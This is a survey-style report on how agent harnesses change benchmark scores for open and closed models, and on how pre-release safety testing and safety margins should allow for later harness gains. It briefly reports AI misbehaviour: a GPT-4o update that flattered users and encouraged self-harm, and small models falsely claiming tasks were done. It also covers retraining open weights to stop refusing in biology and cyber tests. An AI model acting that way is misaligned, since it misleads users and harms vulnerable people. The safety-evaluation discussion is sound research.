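Many people expect gains to shrink as models get stronger, because a strong model makes fewer of the mistakes that a harness guards against. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) argues that each new model learns to do some of the harness's work itself, and engineers then delete that part of the harness. A model with frozen weights can't learn any more of that work. If weaker models do gain more, older open-weight models may benefit more from later harnesses than the newest models do.

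### Ten models on three benchmarks

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much more elaborate harness. They used three benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Pro, for issue repair. They drew 300 of its 731 tasks at random.
- ProgramBench, where the agent gets a working program and has to write source code from scratch that behaves the same way. They drew 70 of its 200 tasks for the ten-model comparison and used all 200 for the two strongest models.
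- GitTaskBench, where the agent has to work out how to use an existing repository to do a practical job. It has 54 tasks.

The table shows how much OpenCode added to the score in mini-SWE-agent, in points. Each family runs from weakest to strongest.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | ProgramBench | GitTaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | about +6 | no consistent gain | no clear gain |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus | shrinking | no consistent gain | no clear gain |
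| Qwen3.6-Max | shrinking | no consistent gain | gains begin |
| Qwen3.7-Max | +2.7 | +8.8 | gain |
| DeepSeek-R1 | little | no consistent gain | no clear gain |
| DeepSeek-V3 | larger gain | no consistent gain | no clear gain |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | larger gain | no consistent gain | gains begin with V3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.6 | +7.3 | gain |

The elaborate harness helps the strongest models least on issue repair, but only the stronger models benefit from it on the two more open-ended benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that issue repair follows a fairly fixed routine that recent models have learned in training, while rebuilding a program requires the model to organise a long job itself. A weak model can't use the extra tools to do that.

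The paper describes both the DeepSeek and Qwen models as open-weight. Anyone can download the DeepSeek weights, but Alibaba uses the names Max and Plus for hosted services, and the Qwen models it releases for download usually have their size in the name, as Qwen3.6-27B does. It is therefore safer to count all five Qwen models here as closed. The evidence on open-weight models then comes from DeepSeek, where the gain on SWE-bench Pro rises before it falls.

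The decline within the Qwen family could be chance, since the two gains differ by 3.3 points with a standard error of about 3. By the earlier estimate for SWE-agent's ablations, a gap on 300 tasks has to exceed about 4 points to be convincing. Qwen3-Max's gain of 6 points is above that threshold, but Qwen3.7-Max's gain of 2.7 is not.

Scores from the public SWE-bench Verified ranking show a steeper decline, though only for closed models. Gains in points are bound to shrink as a model approaches 100%, so it helps to ask what share of the remaining failures a harness fixes:

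$$\text{share of failures fixed} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{100 - p_{\text{old}}}.$$

The next table gives the gain over mini-SWE-agent in points, with this share in brackets.

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.6 (29%) | 5.5 (16%) | |
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (20%) | 4.1 (12%) | |
| An entry listed as "Tools" | 10.4 (22%) | 7.5 (21%) | 5.6 (17%) |

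For OpenHands and SWE-agent, the share falls by almost half from one Sonnet model to the next, so limited room for improvement can't be the only reason gains shrink. For "Tools", the share barely changes. These are published scores, and the runs may have differed in more than the harness.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 34.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, so the choice of harness made almost no difference to its score even though two thirds of the tasks were still unsolved. It took half as many steps and read 37% fewer tokens in OpenCode, whereas Qwen3.7-Max read twice as many tokens in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent.

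### NanoHarness and the gains on ProgramBench

Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, then all together, to find out where the ProgramBench gains come from. They call the full version NanoHarness. Some of the parts are subagents, which are separate runs of the same model that start with an empty history, do one piece of the job and report back. The table shows the change in score on all 200 tasks.

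| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to read, write, edit and find files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Subagents for general software roles | lower | lower |
| Written plan | small gain | small gain |
| Skills the model can load when needed | small gain | larger gain |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All of these (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |
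| *OpenCode instead* | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| *Claude Code instead* | +9.45 | +7.62 |

The full version raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.88 to 50.25 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.14 to 51.35. It includes the two parts that do harm on their own. A version without them might do better, but the study doesn't include one.

The useful subagents study how the original program behaves, compare the new program with it, and review the result before submission. They seem to help by correcting how much the agent investigates. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max checked the behavior of the original jq, a data-processing tool, 133 times, and its own version then passed 25% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it made 43 checks and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, it made only three checks before writing code in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it made 45 checks and passed 75%.

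More activity isn't enough by itself. The general subagents nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tool calls, used half as many tokens again and lowered the score.

Compression did harm here, whereas Fan and colleagues measured large gains from compaction in runs that were overflowing small context windows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in mini-SWE-agent read about 10 million tokens over 142 steps, or 71,000 per step. If the prompt grew steadily, the last one was about twice the average, or 142,000 tokens, far below the 350,000 that Hu and colleagues allowed. Most runs therefore had no overflow to prevent. The compression module also replaces long tool outputs with short previews, which may have caused the harm. With compression on, the model stopped after 54 steps.

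Two features of the design probably inflate the gains. The best subagents and several of the skills suit the benchmark used to evaluate them, and there was no separate set of tasks to check for overfitting. Hu and colleagues also cut the limit on ProgramBench from 1,000 steps to 300, which penalises mini-SWE-agent because it does less in each step. But OpenCode and Claude Code, which weren't built for ProgramBench, gained slightly more than NanoHarness, so overfitting can't explain most of the effect.

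### Models small enough for a laptop

The largest gaps between harnesses occur with very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a harness for open-weight models of one to nine billion parameters. Its main idea is to verify the model's claim that a task is done by checking the working folder. The harness rejects the claim if, for example, a required file is missing.

One study compared Mingbird with three other open-source harnesses, using four models of 2, 4, 12 and 35 billion parameters on 18 tasks that each produce files. Scores range from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Across all models and tasks, 288 runs in total, Mingbird averaged 0.886 and the other harnesses averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, a version of Gemma 4, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the best of the others scored 0.271.

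These averages also show how quickly the advantage fades. Every model has the same number of tasks, so Mingbird's average over the three larger models must be

$$\frac{4 \times 0.886 - 0.821}{3} \approx 0.91.$$

The same calculation gives the runner-up at least 0.75, so Mingbird leads by 0.55 with the 2-billion-parameter model and by at most 0.16 on average with the other three.

The small model mostly failed by stopping early. In the three rival harnesses, 53 of its 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least ninety, and 31 scored zero. One of these harnesses made no tool calls in 21 of its 72 runs across the four models.

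Wang and Huang then switched off five of Mingbird's six checks on completion. On 18 new tasks, with three runs each, the five checks raised scores by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Adding the same instruction to the task's text did not close the gap, so the benefit comes from enforcement. However, the team wrote the harness, the tasks and the scoring program, and ran everything on Windows, while the rival harnesses were designed for cloud models and Unix-style command lines. The main comparison tested release 1.5.0, and the experiment with the checks used a later release.

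*Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, by the developer itayinbarr, reports a second small-model test. It uses a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5 with 9.7 billion parameters on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The model solved 43 exercises (19.1%) in Aider, an established coding tool. It averaged 45.6% over two runs in little-coder, a harness designed around how small models behave.

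Little-coder guards against specific mistakes. Its writing tool blocks attempts to overwrite an existing file and directs the model to edit it instead, which happened on about 57% of the exercises. When the model has used 2,048 reasoning tokens, the harness stops it and has it continue with reasoning switched off. Other code repairs malformed tool calls and breaks up loops.

Both harnesses allow a second attempt after the model has seen which tests failed, so neither score is a single-attempt pass rate. Without the second attempt, little-coder drops to 37.6%. Aider calls the model twice per exercise, while little-coder gives it up to 20 turns and short notes on relevant algorithms. The 26-point gap is therefore between a full agent loop with some built-in knowledge and a much simpler procedure. itayinbarr did not test the safeguards individually.

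In one comparison of little-coder and Aider, the model solved 69 exercises only in little-coder, 11 only in Aider, 32 in both and 113 in neither. Some of the disagreements are luck, since two runs of little-coder differed on about 47 exercises. The 113 failures are more informative because they include three exercises (book-store, react and zebra-puzzle) that the model failed in most or all languages with either harness.

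A harness that helps one model can hinder another of similar size or larger. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), an AI system wrote harnesses for repairing security flaws. The harness it wrote for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 12.2 points. A harness written for Gemma raised Gemma's success rate by 32.2 points.

### Whether structure holds strong models back

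Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that a harness's fixed workflows, tool sets, timeouts and compaction rules are "a crutch" for weak models but become "a cage" for strong ones. They draw on the "bitter lesson", the view that knowledge people build into AI systems helps at first, but general methods eventually do better.

Their own harness has a prompt of about 200 words and one tool, bash. The model sets the time limit for each command and can edit its own history to free up space. After every turn, the harness shows it the context size, the cost so far and the elapsed time.

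In *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, Faisal (2026) reports results for three closed models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Across five benchmarks, Freehand beat the harness made by the model's own developer in all 11 pairings of model and benchmark, by an average of 5.1 points and at about half the cost. The margin was widest on OSWorld 2.1, which tests desktop computer use, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand and 68.3% in Codex.

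*FreeHand Agent Harness* (alokrm, 2026) reports the reverse for weaker models, with the developers' harnesses winning by 5 to 7 points. A small test in *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) did not reproduce this. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weaker of two models, passed all 16 runs in a minimal harness and 14 in a prescriptive one. But the tasks were so easy that the only failures came from a 35-second build that the prescriptive harness cut off at 20 seconds.

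The Freehand and ProgramBench results seem to conflict, because the strongest models did best with the least structure in Freehand and with more structure in ProgramBench. This may be partly because Freehand gives the model control of time limits and memory and reports costs, while mini-SWE-agent, as described here, does none of these. The models also differ. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be strong enough to benefit from subagents but not yet strong enough to do without them. In either case, Freehand's 5 points are a harness gain on some of the best models available, even though they come from removing structure.

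Ramp, a financial software company, also compared developers' own harnesses with a generic one that offers only bash. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) reanalysed the results using an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses in the generic harness.

| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
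|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, ability explains 30% of the variation in the change (p = 0.051). The correlation is 0.55, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.85, so the link could be strong or absent. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same ability, but GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. How closely a developer trains a model around the developer's own harness may matter as much as the model's ability. Arjmandi's comparison of two strong models, which found no average advantage for the developers' harnesses, is consistent with either explanation.

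*ShellBench* tests models at several levels of reasoning effort, which varies a model's strength without changing its weights. For Qwen 3.8 Flash, the gap between the best and worst of five harnesses grew from 11.4 points at the lowest effort to 19.6 at the highest. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it shrank from 13.0 points to 8.3. More reasoning raised both models' average scores but had no consistent effect on the gap between harnesses.

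A strong model can gain a lot from a new harness when the standard one suits it badly. According to 虎嗅网's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the organisers' standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter Harness, at a third less cost.

### The case for a ceiling

Most of the gains with known causes come from removing a loss. The run overflowed the context window, the harness couldn't read a tool call, or the model stopped before it had changed anything. Let $c$ be the share of tasks that a frozen model could solve if the harness never got in the way, and let $\ell$ be the share of those that it loses to such problems. The pass rate is then

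$$p = c\,(1-\ell),$$

and the most that a better harness can add is $c\,\ell$. Each repair leaves less for the next one. When $\ell$ reaches zero, the pass rate stops at $c$, however good the engineering.

Some measurements are already close to that point. Mistral-Medium-3.5 edited the code in nearly every run in Fan and colleagues' best set-up, so getting it to edit in the rest would add less than a point. The same limit applies to the earlier split between delivering a patch and getting it right, because once nearly every patch applies, only better patches can raise the score.

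This explains why weak models tend to gain more on ordinary tasks. Mingbird's 2-billion-parameter model had a very high $\ell$ because most of its runs ended almost at once. It also explains why some weak models gain nothing. If $c$ is close to zero, as it may be for Terra and Luna on ARC-AGI-3, a harness has nothing to recover. Gains should be largest for models that are capable of solving a task but keep failing to carry out the solution, which would fit the rise and fall in gains across the DeepSeek family.

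Strong models also still have some losses that a better harness could prevent. Arjmandi found that 22 of the 81 runs that hit the time limit had already produced a patch that passed the tests. A harness that detected when the work was finished could have ended those runs sooner, and one that discards timed-out runs would lose correct patches.

### Longer tasks and added abilities

The argument for a ceiling treats $c$ and $\ell$ as fixed, and both can change. Longer tasks raise $\ell$. Suppose that each step carries a 0.1% risk of a harness problem that ruins the run. A run then survives $n$ steps with probability $(1 - 0.001)^n$. Halving the risk to 0.05% has very different effects at different lengths:

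| Steps | Survive at 0.1% risk | Survive at 0.05% risk | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 60.6% | 23.9 |

The risk is hypothetical, and a good harness lets a model recover from many problems. But a flaw too small to notice on a short bug fix can determine whether a long project succeeds. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max took 44 steps per task on SWE-bench Pro and 104 on ProgramBench, where OpenCode's advantage was also larger. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running apps* (2026) describes harnesses for building complete applications without human help and reports that earlier versions performed "well above baseline".

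Fan and colleagues' results also show that overflow can hurt a stronger model more. Preventing it in the smallest window added 49 points for Nemotron 550B on SWE-bench Verified but only 12 for the 30B version. The larger model could solve far more tasks, so a run that ended early was more likely to be one it would otherwise have solved.

A harness can also raise $c$ by adding search, checking or delegation. The NanoHarness subagents that compare the new program with the original probably raise it, because they find errors that the model would otherwise have submitted. Kimi K3's chemistry tools went further and did some of the work in code.

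Choosing among several attempts also helps. Kwok, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each Terminal-Bench task and had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among the runs, which raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%. This isn't a harness-only gain, because it uses extra attempts and a second model. It also can't help on a task where every attempt fails.

A model needs some ability to check its own work well. When Ye and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B review its own steps on the chemistry problems, the reviewing copy replaced 66% of them. Without the evolved guidance, the review lowered the score from 16% to 12%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, scored about the same with and without such a review, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained from guided review on spreadsheets. Adding abilities such as self-review may therefore help strong models more, while fixing basic failures helps weak ones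 more.

### Levelling off on one benchmark

On a fixed set of tasks, gains have to level off, because no score can exceed 100%. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had almost reached that limit on SWE-Bench Pro V2. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes an experiment by the programmer Naresh Jain with a single task, building a web service. GPT-6 Sol passed all ten runs with or without a harness of specifications and automatic checks, which multiplied the number of tokens by about ten. With the harness, a cheaper model went from three passes to ten. Some of that improvement came from extra information about the task, because the specifications included worked examples of how to handle failures.

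A result like GPT-6 Sol's shows only that the task was too easy to reveal a difference. Testing whether gains level off more generally requires running the same unchanged model on harder or longer tasks. Among models with published weights, the closest example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode added 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and 7.3 on ProgramBench.

Part of the contrast for DeepSeek-V4-Pro may come from how the two benchmarks are scored. SWE-bench Pro gives no credit for a partial fix, while the ProgramBench score appears to average the share of tests passed, so it reflects smaller improvements. Lewis saw a similar difference within FeatureBench, where better context handling raised the share of tests fixed but hardly changed the number of tasks solved.

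DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied on mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, but that doesn't show a third harness would add nothing. On SWE-bench Pro, the closed GPT-5.3-Codex gained about 6 points from MemoHarness, which uses records of past tasks. Neither mini-SWE-agent nor OpenCode gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro such records.

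## How safety tests at release allow for later harnesses

Safety testers must judge a model's risks before its weights are published, without knowing what harnesses people will later build for it. They check, for example, whether the model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why a mistake is harder to correct with open weights. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Developers also can't monitor downloaded copies, and users can switch off any filter that runs outside the model.

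Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives carefully written prompts and access to outside tools as examples. Because no tester can try everything, a cautious one also adds a safety margin, an allowance for what the test missed and for later improvements. If $s$ is the measured score, $m$ the margin and $T$ the score at which the model would count as dangerous, the model passes only if

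$$s + m < T.$$

If a model scores 38% and the threshold is 50%, it passes with a margin of 8 points but fails with a margin of 20. Real decisions rest on several tests and on expert judgement, but they also involve choosing a margin. Better elicitation raises the score $s$ and so justifies a smaller margin $m$.

### Measuring improvements in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to estimate the size of later improvements. It surveyed ways to improve a finished model, including better prompts, agent harnesses and fine-tuning. Because benchmarks use different scales, it converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

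To calculate it, take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score with the new method. Then estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach that score without the method. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One example is LATS, a harness that explores a tree of possible solutions, tests them and has the model reflect on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Outside estimates put the training compute at about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations for GPT-3.5 and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4. The harness therefore raised the score more than a roughly tenfold increase in training compute did.

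LATS also needs about 80 times as much compute per problem, because it searches up to eight levels deep, with five candidates per level and two model calls per candidate. With a fixed token budget, the gain would probably be much smaller.

Most methods in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some exceeded 20, but many of them involve retraining. Toolformer, for example, which had a gain above 20 on some benchmarks, is a model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine. Some estimates are also very rough. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on a set of trivia questions from a line through two data points. A high value can also mean that more training compute hardly helps on that benchmark, rather than that the method is especially good.

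Because later improvements might make a model dangerous, Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability currently thought dangerous. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to project future gains in the same unit that Davidson and colleagues use, but they warn that their work involves a lot of guesswork.

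### A smaller gain in a direct test

Three months after that survey, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a direct measurement of how much further training and a better harness improved GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks. The raw version of GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks in a basic harness. OpenAI's further training raised the score by 26 points, to about 30%. METR then improved the harness with better prompts, more tools and a second trained model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes added another 8 points, which could be due to chance.

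A rough conversion makes the two studies comparable. The 26-point gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. By the estimate above, that replacement represents about ten times as much training compute. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to a factor of

$$10^{8/26} \approx 2.$$

METR's harness work therefore helped about as much as doubling training compute, well below most of the 2023 estimates. Both the compute ratio and the 8 points are uncertain, but the difference is plausible because Davidson and colleagues relied on papers that introduced new methods, and inventors tend to choose benchmarks on which their method does well. METR tested its harness on tasks it had not used to develop it.

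METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Developers may have trained their models less on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, which would leave more easy gains. With the same model, two open-source harnesses also did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a careless choice of harness can make a model look safer than it is.

### Failures that a later harness could fix

METR (2024) also released elicitation guidelines that day. They aim to estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without requiring testers to do all that work themselves. Testers first improve the agent on a set of development tasks. They then run it on separate test tasks and sort the failures into three types:

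- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The harness may have cut off part of the instructions, or the agent may have given up with most of its budget unspent. Testers fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Testers try to reduce them on the development tasks but count any that remain in the test.
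- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A longer summary of old history, for example, preserves more detail but fills the context window sooner. Testers can treat these as spurious, or fix what they can on the development tasks and count the rest.

Many of the failures in earlier sections are spurious by this definition, including patches lost by an adapter and runs cut off at an output limit. In the earlier formula $p = c\,(1-\ell)$, correcting them moves the score from $p$ towards the ceiling $c$. The correction can overshoot $c$, because a run that lost its patch might have been wrong anyway. It also doesn't account for a harness that raises $c$, such as the one with chemistry tools that Kimi K3 wrote.

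At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. METR recommends checking these claims later, either by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the forecast with what agents can do by then. Anyone could run such a check on an open-weight model. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

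### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

Even with good guidelines, a tester's own harness might be much worse than the products people use. The critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls METR's harness "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested that claim with two closed models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

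METR normally uses one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It resampled the results many times to judge the role of chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

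METR repeated its Claude Code test of Opus 4.5 with a budget of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered more help to a user who wasn't there, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan to the end. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could make both products moderately better at these tasks.

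Preliminary results suggest that each model was already running in the better of METR's two harnesses, so the comparison may slightly favour METR. It is still consistent with Liu and Han's finding that a simple harness can match an elaborate product. The comparison can't show what harnesses will add in later years, because all four harnesses date from about the same time.

METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its test agents work alone. An attacker can watch the agent and correct it, so a test without a human may understate what a person could do with the same model and harness.

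### Rules in the European Union

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers both elicitation and later improvements. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a few providers of the most advanced models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed about 5 to 15 providers. The chapter probably doesn't apply to many of the smaller open-weight models in earlier sections.

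Companies that sign the code commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They must also match the harnesses and tools they expect people to use with the model, including those already in use with similar models. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for weak elicitation and for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The code requires only that the margin be appropriate and gives no figure.

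After release, companies must still monitor how people use the model, for example by following software repositories and public forums. They must update their risk report if new tools or more computing per task materially change what the model can do. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

For open weights, these later duties offer less protection. The code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but a company can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. It can delay publication and offer limited access first, which the code also lists as an option. Once the weights are public, protection depends largely on whether the margin was large enough.

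METR has used a margin measured in time instead of points. Its finding that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk rested partly on what METR called an "aggressive extrapolation" of the time horizon over the next six months. That works if the developer tests again before the period ends and can act on the results. A model with published weights would need a much longer forecast.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

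According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous risk assessment of open weights should include reasonable ways an attacker could modify the model. In tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI retrained copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The tests assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

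On average, the retrained copies scored lower than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either. Testing retrained copies goes further than the usual practice for open-weight models. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests.

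Retraining was the main method, and less work went into the harness. In one cybersecurity experiment, the harness had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best, which helped only slightly. None of the extra methods, which also included another form of retraining, added more than four points.

The failures suggest that a better harness might have raised the scores further. The model misunderstood time limits, waited on slow commands and gave up too early. Several harnesses in earlier sections reduce such problems. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harnesses were simple and that subagents or specialised software might have raised the scores. But OpenAI presumably avoided the poor fit between harness and model seen in outside tests of gpt-oss, since it knew which tools and message format the model had learned in training.

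### How large the margin should be

The main argument for a large margin is that a developer can't match everyone who will later work on a published model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that much better harnesses or training methods could make open models far more dangerous over time. It recommends forecasting and monitoring such improvements, although monitoring can only give a warning once the weights are published.

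Automated harness search strengthens this argument, because testers at release can't use harness-writing models that don't exist yet. Large improvements can also be cheap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports a gain of more than 40% on a security benchmark for under $36 of computing, though that gain doesn't separate harness changes from retraining.

The argument for a small margin is that careful testers have gained little from further work on the harness. METR's work added 8 points in 2024, and in 2026 it found no significant advantage for the leading products. OpenAI's extra methods added at most 4 points, and Qwen Code showed no clear improvement over 35 releases. Many of the largest gains came from fixing failures visible in the transcripts, which a careful tester can correct for before release.

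Too large a margin can keep useful models from the public, including safety researchers, and may prevent little harm if equally capable weights are already available. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. But Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on that comparison alone, since a series of small increases in capability could still lead to a dangerous model.

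The right margin therefore depends on the kind of task and how well the testers did their work. If they ran the model only once in a basic harness, a margin of 20 points would not be excessive, given how much some models gain from a harness that suits them better. If they tried several good harnesses and corrected the spurious failures, about 10 points seems reasonable for general harness improvements, plus an allowance for chance.

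That would be too little for a narrow task that code can partly do. Kimi K3's chemistry harness added 25 to 32 points to the open models' scores, enough to raise the model in the opening example from 38% to well above its 50% threshold. Before release, testers could reduce this uncertainty by having the strongest available model write a harness for the dangerous task, then measuring the gain on new problems.
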